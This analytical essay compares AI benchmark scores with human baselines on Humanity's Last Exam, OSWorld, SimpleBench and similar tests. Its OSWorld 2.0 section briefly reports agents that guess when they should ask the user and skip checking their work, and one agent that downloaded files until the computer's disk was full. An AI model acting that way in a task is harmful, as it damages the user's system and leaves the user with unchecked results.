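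Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that outside this range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability could appear on the chart as several doublings.

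### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own research, which avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

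These rates are far below the 97% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on RE-Bench's eight-hour problems in February. If success falls steadily with task length, OpenAI's two October figures imply that its agents complete half of the tasks that take humans a little over two hours. METR's equivalent figure for models released earlier in the year is 11 or 12 hours, about five times as long. The models and the standards for success differ, and OpenAI had to estimate both the human hours and the outcomes, but the gap is large and in the direction one would expect from the messiness ratings.

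Agents' success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and only 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code is usually easier to check than a research idea, so the 25% figure suggests that an automatic score isn't enough to make a task easy for agents. The systems that run finished models are large and specific to one company, so familiarity with them may matter a lot.

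In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from the company data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He is right about the current level, but slow growth at 80% does not mean that progress on real tasks has been slow overall. The success rate doubled in seven months for two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled for longer ones. Agents seem to be improving quickly at completing such tasks some of the time, and more slowly at completing them reliably.

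People also remain central to research at Anthropic, where METR reviewed internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of this acceleration came from using AI. Most of it came from researchers using models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

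METR cautions that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most useful.

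## Humanity's Last Exam and its missing human score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions on academic subjects from algebra to classical ballet. Each has one short answer that a program can check, which makes the test very different from open-ended research, where there is no answer key. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released HLE in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. They take such scores as a sign of a large gap between AI and "the expert human frontier".

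The scores alone can't show how large that gap was. HLE excluded questions that the best models of 2024 could answer, and its main results table lists only models. Determining whether AI has crossed the human range on HLE therefore requires an estimate of what people would score.

### How the makers built the exam

Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, 11% on biology and medicine, 10% on computer science, 9% on physics and 7% on chemistry. About a quarter are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest need an exact answer. The solver also has to understand an image in 14% of the questions.

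Many of the topics are very narrow. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse from a Hebrew psalm and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) quotes an easier question, which asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology.

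The makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper. A question had to get through several steps:

1. The author entered a question, an answer and an explanation. The question had to be original and hard to look up.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. Two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also tried the questions without images. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed.
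3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements. They did not have to check the author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.
4. The organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the final questions.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) report more than 70,000 attempts at the second step in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About 13,000 questions got past the models, and 6,000 of those remained after the first round of review.

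The exam had 3,000 questions when it came out. The makers then paid members of the public to find errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a web search, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* dates the final set of 2,500 to 3 April 2025 and says that models scored about the same on it as before. The makers also keep a private set of questions they can use to check whether developers have fitted their models too closely to the public ones.

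### Why the first scores had to be low

The second step is adversarial filtering. With a strict filter, the models used in it score near zero on the finished exam, regardless of their ability.

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, of which a strong model can answer 900 and a weak model 100. If the makers remove every question the strong model answers correctly, 100 remain, and the strong model scores 0% on them. If they filter with the weak model instead, 900 remain, and the weak model also scores 0%. A person who can answer 600 of the original questions, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the models', would score about 60% on either exam. On the first exam, she would score about 60 points higher than the strong model, even though it scored 30 points higher than she did on the original questions.

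HLE's filter worked in much the same way. About 57,000 attempts went no further. If most of them failed because a model gave the right answer, models could already answer about four-fifths of the questions the specialists first thought of. The true share is uncertain, because specialists could change a question and try again, and some may have given up for other reasons. Still, the exam probably consists of the hardest fifth of a much larger pool, judged by which questions the models got wrong.

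The models used in the filter still scored above zero because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The multiple-choice questions support this warning. They make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options, so someone who guessed blindly on all of them and left the rest blank would score at most 4.8% on average. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The filter had selected questions on which these models tended to pick a wrong option, so their scores don't show that they knew less than a person guessing at random.

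A filter can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose another model can also answer 900 of the 1,000 questions, including 50 of the 100 that the strong model failed. It will score 50% on the exam, although it is no better overall.

This doesn't seem to have happened much with HLE at first. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had no part in the filter, yet scored only 3.0% and 6.6%. DeepSeek-R1, also not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. So the questions were hard for language models of that period in general, and the later rise in scores probably reflects real improvement, though models may not have improved by the same amount on academic questions as a whole.

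### Scores in 2025 and 2026

HLE results are easy to confuse because some cover the full exam, some cover only the 86% of questions without images, and some come from models with tools such as web search. The table gives scores without tools.

| Date | Model | Full exam | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high setting | | 13.4% |
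| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 33.4% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 39.0% |

The full-exam scores for 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety, as reported by 전 (2026) in *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*. The text-only scores for the same year come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Chinese company Alibaba that averaged five runs of each question. The text-only scores are two to four points higher, but the two groups may have used different settings, so the images may not be the cause. For o1, leaving out the images barely changed the score.

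Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the highest score by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science. Later figures are unconfirmed. Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly scored 61.4% on the text-only questions in September 2026, and the highest reported score with tools is 65.0%.

Two-fifths of the exam is mathematics, so a model can raise its overall score a lot by improving in that subject alone. On the text-only questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 5.6 points overall. It scored 18.6% in mathematics, against o1's 7.4%, and that difference accounts for at least 4.6 of the 5.6 points. In the humanities, o3-mini scored lower than o1, with 5.2% against 8.8%.

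Scores with tools are harder to interpret. The makers removed questions whose answers early search models could look up, which should have made web search less useful for the rest. But the questions and answers have been public since 2025, so a model that searches the web may find the answer to the exact question. Public answers can also help a model without tools if they end up in its training data, so the makers list models released after the exam separately.

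### What a person would score

"Human performance" on HLE could mean one person's score on the whole exam, a specialist's score on questions in their own field, or the collective score of everyone who wrote the questions. These three scores would probably differ greatly.

An ordinary adult would have to guess on nearly every question in the exam and would score about 5% at most. Specialists would do better in their own subject but not in most of the others. A chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly would get only 7% from those questions. Even the question authors know few of the answers from their own work. According to SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026), Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, which is a large number for one author but less than 3% of the exam.

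Mathematicians have the best chance of a high score. One who solved every mathematics question would get 41%, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions in other subjects would add at most three points. No mathematician is likely to manage this, since the questions come from many branches of mathematics and some need knowledge that is rare outside their branch. A polymath could add points from physics and computer science, but would presumably miss many mathematics questions. The best individual score is therefore probably below 44%, unless the person has months to study and a good library. The exam has no time limit or other set conditions for human test-takers, so even this comparison is loosely defined.

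| Human score | Likely value | Best AI score by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult, whole exam | About 5% or less | Higher since o1 |
| Best individual, whole exam | Probably under 44% | Probably higher since early 2026 |
| Specialist, own field | Unknown, probably under 85% | Unknown |
| All authors together | Close to 100% | Lower |

If these estimates are roughly right, o1 was already inside the human range when the exam came out, and Gemini 3 Deep Think was above it about a year later. AI would then have passed human performance on HLE quickly, although people usually cite it as a test on which AI lagged far behind humans. But every human value in the table is inferred from how the exam was built. A measured score, even from a dozen people on a few hundred questions, would be much better evidence.

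The natural way to test the claim that AI falls short of experts is to compare it with specialists working in their own field. Live Science writes that human experts "score around 90% in their respective domains", but it doesn't say who took the questions, how many they answered, or who measured the result. The figure's origin is untraced, and although it may come from a real test, it is hard to reconcile with the exam makers' own checks.

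In those checks, Phan and colleagues had experts from leading American universities review samples of 300 questions, and let the question writers defend their answers. The experts still disagreed with the official answer for an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. A specialist who rejects an official answer even after hearing the case for it is unlikely to have given that answer unprompted. So specialists should match the official answers at most about 85% of the time, and probably less, because many could not solve every question whose answer they accept. They could score 90% only on a set of questions that was unusually easy or had unusually few disputed answers.

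The makers also recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. This seems to be the closest they came to testing humans, but they did it to find errors. Phan and colleagues report how often people disagreed with an answer, not how often people could work it out themselves.

An expert's score would also depend heavily on how broadly a "field" is defined. A question's author knows the answer, and a colleague who studies the same kind of bird muscle may know it too, but an ornithologist who works on migration may not. ARC Prize required a second person to solve each ARC-AGI-2 question unaided, but Humanity's Last Exam had no such requirement. GPQA Diamond, an earlier expert test on which AI quickly passed human performance, does have measured scores for specialists.

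The question writers' collective score is close to 100%, because one of them supplied each official answer. "The expert human frontier" seems to mean something like this collective score. On the ARC puzzles, the best individuals came within a few points of the collective score. On HLE, the gap is probably more than 50 points, because no one can be a specialist in a hundred subjects. A model that scores 60% could therefore be well above every individual and still far below the question writers as a group. The best models in late 2026 are very likely in this position, but nobody has shown it by testing people.

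### Wrong answers

The authors' collective score is close to 100% only if it is measured against the official answers. Some of those answers are wrong, and adversarial filtering makes such errors more common.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. A model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong, so the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the author. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Better models would raise it further. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the remaining exam would be faulty.

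FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the best-known audit in July 2025. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29%.

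Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's result comes from how many experts must object before a question is flagged. If one is enough, the 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Phan and colleagues argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others have missed. They also say that some questions draw on their writers' own experiments, which published papers may not cover, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

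These points are reasonable, since a published paper can be wrong and the person who did the experiment may know better. But the makers' method also gives a say to question authors, who are unlikely to be neutral with a prize and a co-authorship at stake. And if only the author can confirm an answer, others have no good way to tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong. The rate for these subjects seems likely to be between 18% and 29%.

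Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts, several AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affect only the question writer's explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

One of their corrections concerns speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster. A draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a target model accepts it with probability

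min(1, P_target ÷ P_draft)

where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models give to that piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was that it is less than 1, because graphics processors calculate the two steps in slightly different ways and small numerical differences creep in. An engineer who has seen this happen could defend the original answer. But the effect belongs to the hardware rather than the method, and a model that answered "1" had good reason to.

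Models scored much higher after the corrections.

| Model | Original text-only exam | Corrected text-only exam | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

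The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed. They don't give the number of these questions alongside these results, but it can be worked out from the scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 on the whole text-only exam, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of the exam. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share.

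The revised questions were easier than the rest of the exam. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, compared with 29% overall. The filter would produce this pattern because it let sound questions into HLE only if they were too hard for the models of 2024, but could let in faulty questions however easy they were.

Another possible explanation is that Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find errors and suggest corrections, which may have pulled the new answers towards those that models tend to give. Some of the researchers also belong to the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, two of which were in the study. But human experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals, so any such bias probably accounts for only a small part of the rise.

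Wrong answers in the answer key also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On HLE, models state how confident they are in each answer. Calibration error is the typical gap between that confidence and their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63% to 28% after correction, because in many cases the model had been sure of a right answer that was marked wrong.

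### The highest attainable score

Someone who knew the true answer to every question would still lose marks wherever the official answer is wrong:

highest honest score = share of sound questions + share of faulty questions × chance of matching a faulty answer

If the makers' 15.4% is the share of faulty questions and a knowledgeable person never matches a faulty answer, the limit is about 85%. If every question that Zhai and colleagues reworded or re-answered was faulty, 26% of the questions were faulty. Models matched 8% to 20% of the original answers to those questions, which puts the limit at 76% to 79%. That range is probably too low, since some of the changes only fixed notation, but some of the 689 uncertain questions may be faulty too.

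Given a limit of 76% to 85% for an honest test-taker, Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% was 57% to 64% of the attainable marks. If Claude Opus 5.5 did score 61.4%, it earned 72% to 81% of the attainable marks, and its remaining gap is about 15 to 24 points rather than the 39 that separate its score from 100%. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because the easiest way to get one is to have seen the official answers, including the wrong ones.

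Several groups have produced cleaner versions of the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of biology and chemistry questions, and Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, which they would keep correcting and extending. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out how that company ranks models, listed the original exam as a legacy test by late October 2026. The company's ranking now uses HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge that models answer without tools. Scores on these versions aren't directly comparable with the series that began with o1's 8.0%, because the questions differ. Zhai and colleagues' corrections alone raised the same models' scores by 8 to 12 points.

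## Computer use and common sense on OSWorld and SimpleBench

OSWorld and SimpleBench test things that most people can do, such as clearing a browser's cookies or noticing that marbles fall out of an upturned mug, whereas an ordinary adult could answer almost nothing on Humanity's Last Exam without guessing. AI models did badly on these two tests as well, when they were already passing exams written for specialists. In 2024, the best model completed 12% of OSWorld's computer tasks, while students who had never used the software completed 72%.

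Models have since passed the average human score on OSWorld and probably on SimpleBench, a test of common sense. They spent about two years below that average on both tests. It is much less clear how long they will stay within the human range, because nobody has measured how well the best people do.

### A typical OSWorld task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks on a virtual computer that runs the Ubuntu operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the browser Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. About a quarter need more than one program.

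In one task, the agent has to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in Chrome. It receives the instruction and a picture of the screen, and replies with an action, such as a click at a chosen point. The virtual computer carries out the action and returns a new picture. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 tests. A script then checks the browser's cookie data to see whether Amazon's cookies are gone. The agent can use any method, because the script checks only the final state of the computer.

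Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature the software no longer has, and the right response is to declare failure. A program that immediately declared failure on every task would therefore score 8.1%, more than any model outside the GPT-4 family scored in the first tests.

### Students and the first models

The human score of 72.36% on OSWorld comes from computer-science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. It equals 267 out of 369, so Xie and colleagues probably counted one attempt per task, which makes it an average of individual attempts rather than a collective score. With so few attempts, the true average could be about 5 points higher or lower.

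The students took a median of 112 seconds per task. They solved about 85% of the tasks that take people less than a minute and 81% of those that take one to three minutes, but only half of the longer ones. Human scores therefore probably vary widely. Someone who uses these programs every day might solve nearly all the tasks, while an adult with less computer experience than a computer-science student might score well below 72%.

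The best model score was 12.24%, from a version of GPT-4 that received a text list of the items on the screen and their positions. Models that received only an image of the screen, as people do, scored at most 5.8%.

Xie and colleagues blame the agents' failures on misplaced clicks and a lack of knowledge about the software. More than 75% of the 550 failed runs they examined included clicks in the wrong place, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. One agent, asked to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, could not find the right menu and tried things at random until it ran out of steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that models had little to learn from because the internet has few detailed records of people operating software.

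OSWorld's own results show that poor aim explains only part of the gap. The text list gives the position of each item, which should prevent most misplaced clicks. It raised GPT-4o's score from 5.0% to 11.4%, still 61 points below the students. The agents were also easily thrown off by changes that most people would simply undo, such as a moved window. On 28 tasks that the agents usually did fairly well, moving or shrinking the window or covering the screen with other programs cut their success rate by roughly 60 to 80%.

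### When models passed the students

XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, revised the test in July 2025 and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. The lab fixed more than 300 problems, some caused by ambiguous instructions or websites that had changed. Scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, and the students took the old one. If faulty checks caused some of their failures, people would do better on the new version.

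| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with a text list of the screen | 12.2% (old version) |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent | 74.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

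The benchmark team runs the agents itself for its verified results, according to the *OSWorld* website. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces those results. The earliest one above 72.36% is dated 11 December 2025 and belongs to Agent S3, which combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and submitted the one it chose from ten attempts at each task. It scored 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt. The students apparently had one attempt each, so the fairer date for passing their score is February 2026, when Lenovo's HIPPO Agent scored 74.5% without repeated attempts.

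Both of those systems put extra software around models from other companies. In March 2026, a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, outscored the students without such help. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI measured this score itself, but other models soon achieved similar verified scores.

AI thus scored below the students' average for 20 to 23 months. If ordinary adults would score lower than the students, AI reached the human range earlier, perhaps in the second half of 2025.

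Claude Fable 5 may still be within the human range, because no individual is known to have taken the whole test. Its score of 86.0% is slightly above even the students' average on the shortest tasks, so it is clearly better than a typical newcomer to the software, but whether it is better than an experienced user is unknown. The higher score of 90.2% is less useful for comparison with people because that agent could also write code. In the 2024 tests, agents already did better than people on tasks that a few commands can solve, such as recording the processor's activity for 30 seconds. One agent was told to cut a video with GIMP but used a command-line program instead.

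### Longer tasks on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's successor to the test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent must claim back an employee's travel expenses. It reads a guide to the company's old claims website, finds the right amounts in a pile of receipts, and compares them with emails and bank records. It must also find the employee's details in an earlier claim, deal with a new email that arrives while it works, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the form.

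The test has two scores. The full-completion score counts only tasks completed entirely correctly. The partial-credit score also gives credit for unfinished work, based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

| Date | Model | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
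| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | | 70.2% (offline tasks) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 72.6% (offline tasks) |

The best full-completion score in June was 20.6%, from a model that scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Its attempts cost about $72 per task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives a slightly higher score for Alibaba's model in August, but this is the developers' own figure and the difference is less than one task.

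OpenAI published only partial-credit scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a newer version of the test and only for the tasks that work without the internet. These scores suggest a large improvement since June, but they don't show how many tasks the models completed. In June, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7, but its completion rate was five percentage points lower.

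The low full-completion scores don't prove that AI is below the human range. Two people completed each task while XLANG Lab was checking it, but there is no success rate for people who had not helped to prepare the test. They would probably make mistakes too. Someone who gets each of 27 independent checkpoints right 99% of the time would complete the whole task 76% of the time, or 44% of the time at 97% per checkpoint. Many tasks also need specialised software for engineering drawings or music, which most adults have never opened. A skilled professional would very likely beat 20.6%, but an ordinary adult might not.

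XLANG Lab explains the failures quite differently than it did in 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents now click and write code well, but forget instructions, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes.

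Some decline with task length is inevitable, since longer tasks give both people and agents more chances to make mistakes. But agents also make some mistakes that few people would. One agent noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

### Questions that invite the wrong answer

SimpleBench tests this sort of everyday judgement with written questions. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%.

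An invented question shows the style:

Tom drops three marbles into an open mug every minute for four minutes. He holds the mug upside down over the sink for a minute, then carries it into the garden. How many marbles are in the mug when he gets there: 0, 3, 9, 12, 15 or 16?

The answer is 0, because the marbles fell into the sink. The question needs no arithmetic and is easy for anyone who pictures the mug. It is hard for readers who treat it as a school maths problem, because they may multiply three by four and choose 12, or count the minute at the sink as well and choose 15.

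GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is below chance and suggests that it was misled by the wrong options rather than choosing at random.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | 51.6% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 62.4% |
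| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |

The June 2026 score, just below the human average of 83.7%, comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records. The September score comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company that copied the leaderboard on 8 September. The copy also shows GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, but Tabbit labels the figures as unverified. According to the introduction on SimpleBench's own site in November, people still outperformed every model and the best score was Claude Fable's 81.9%, but the introduction may be out of date. Artificial Analysis lists newer models from November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so the September scores may no longer be the highest.

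If the September figures are right, AI models scored below the human average on SimpleBench for about two years and then passed it. But that average, 83.7%, comes from only nine people.

### What nine people can show

According to Tabbit, the nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. With 225 answers in total, their average score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, even if the nine were typical of people in general. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is too small to show that it is better than the average person.

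The nine results reveal even less about the width of the human range. Suppose that all nine people were equally good and each had an 83.7% chance of answering any question correctly. Luck alone would still spread their scores on 25 questions, with a standard deviation of

√(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 25) ≈ 7.4 points

The best and worst of nine such people would typically be about 22 points apart. Scores from 72% to 94% are therefore consistent with people differing greatly in this kind of reasoning or not at all. Even if the differences were real, the best of nine volunteers is probably much worse than the best person in the world.

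In September 2024, Philip, the benchmark's author, wrote that English speakers, including bright high-school students, could score over 90%. If some people can do that consistently, the top of the human range is above Claude Fable 5.1's score, and AI is still within that range. The bottom of the range is just as uncertain, but if many adults would score about 75%, Gemini 3 Pro had already entered it in November 2025.

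### Missing common sense or selected questions

SimpleBench attributes the models' low scores to their reliance on memorised knowledge and on recalling reasoning patterns that roughly fit the question. A question with several numbers and a repeated action resembles many maths exercises, so a model does the calculation those exercises usually require. SimpleBench also suggests that GPT-4o did especially badly because OpenAI had optimised it for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

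One objection is that models may understand the situation but assume the question is an ordinary exercise, much as people do when they hear a riddle. But the standard instructions were already to choose the most realistic answer, and a prompt written specially for the benchmark improved scores only slightly, so any such misunderstanding was hard to correct.

The choice of questions must also explain part of the gap. Epoch AI says the questions were meant to be easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. As with the ARC puzzles, this lowers the first scores but can't easily explain the later rise from 27.5% to above 80%. Models could have improved by learning to expect trick questions, by reasoning more carefully about physical situations, or both, and the total score doesn't show which.

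### Predicting where a ball will land

In the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, the model sees a picture of a ball above a series of ramps and has to say which of three buckets the ball will land in. There are 100 pictures with different arrangements of ramps, and guessing would score about 33%. Epoch AI's *VPCT* reports that three volunteers all scored 100%.

The current best model score is unconfirmed. All three people tested got every question right, so a model that misses even one scores below the human range. Any delay on this test therefore counts as time below that range, with no time inside it. As on ARC-AGI-1, though, harder questions might separate people who all score close to 100%.

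Epoch AI says the test requires a basic understanding of how a ball rolls down a ramp, changes direction and drops to the next one. The prompt includes a reminder to consider gravity, the angle of each line and a slight bounce, but a model that fails may still have misread the picture. If it places the end of a ramp slightly too far to the left, it can reason correctly and still choose the wrong bucket, much as the first OSWorld agents planned correctly but clicked in the wrong place.

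## How the crossings compare

On most of these tests, researchers measured how well an average person does but not how well the best person could do. The table gives the dates and adds GPQA Diamond, a science exam on which AI passed specialists quickly. "Est." marks a value inferred from how the test works.

| Benchmark | Introduced | Lower human reference | Upper human reference | Lower passed | Upper passed | Time below | Time inside |
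|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | 60.2%, average worker | 98%, best known tester (other puzzles) | Dec 2024 | By Oct 2026 | About 5 years | Just under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | About 60%, average person | Not measured | Late 2025 or Feb 2026 | Unknown | 9–11 months | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Not measured (est. under 64%) | Not measured | Sept 2026 (est.) | Unknown | 5–6 months | Unknown |
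| RE-Bench | Nov 2024 | Not measured (est. near the starting code's score) | No overall score for the best expert | By Nov 2023 | Unknown | None | Probably 2¼ years or more |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | Not measured (est. 5%) | Not measured (est. under 44%) | By release (est.) | Early 2026 (est.) | None (est.) | About 1 year (est.) |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 72.4%, students; other adults not measured | Not measured | Dec 2025 to Mar 2026 | Unknown | 20–23 months | Unknown |
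| SimpleBench | Mid-2024 | 83.7%, nine people | Not measured | Sept 2026 (unconfirmed) | Unknown | About 2 years | Unknown |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 21.9%, non-specialists; ordinary adults not measured | 69.7% and 81.2%, specialists' averages; best individual not measured | By release | Sept and Dec 2024 | None | 10–13 months after release |

Only ARC-AGI-1 has a measured score for both an average person and a very good one, and those two scores come from different puzzles. The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for each benchmark. Vahdati and colleagues date ARC-AGI-3 to July 2025, when ARC Prize released a preview with six games. Counting from then would lengthen its time below human performance from about 6 months to about 14.

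### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. It is the hardest part of GPQA, a set of 448 questions that researchers from New York University, Anthropic and Meta designed so that people could not simply find the answers by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who had PhDs or were working towards them scored 65% on the full set. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

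On the Diamond questions, the specialists scored 81.2% and the non-specialists 21.9%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores on AI tests, lists both figures, along with 69.7% for a second group of specialists that OpenAI recruited.

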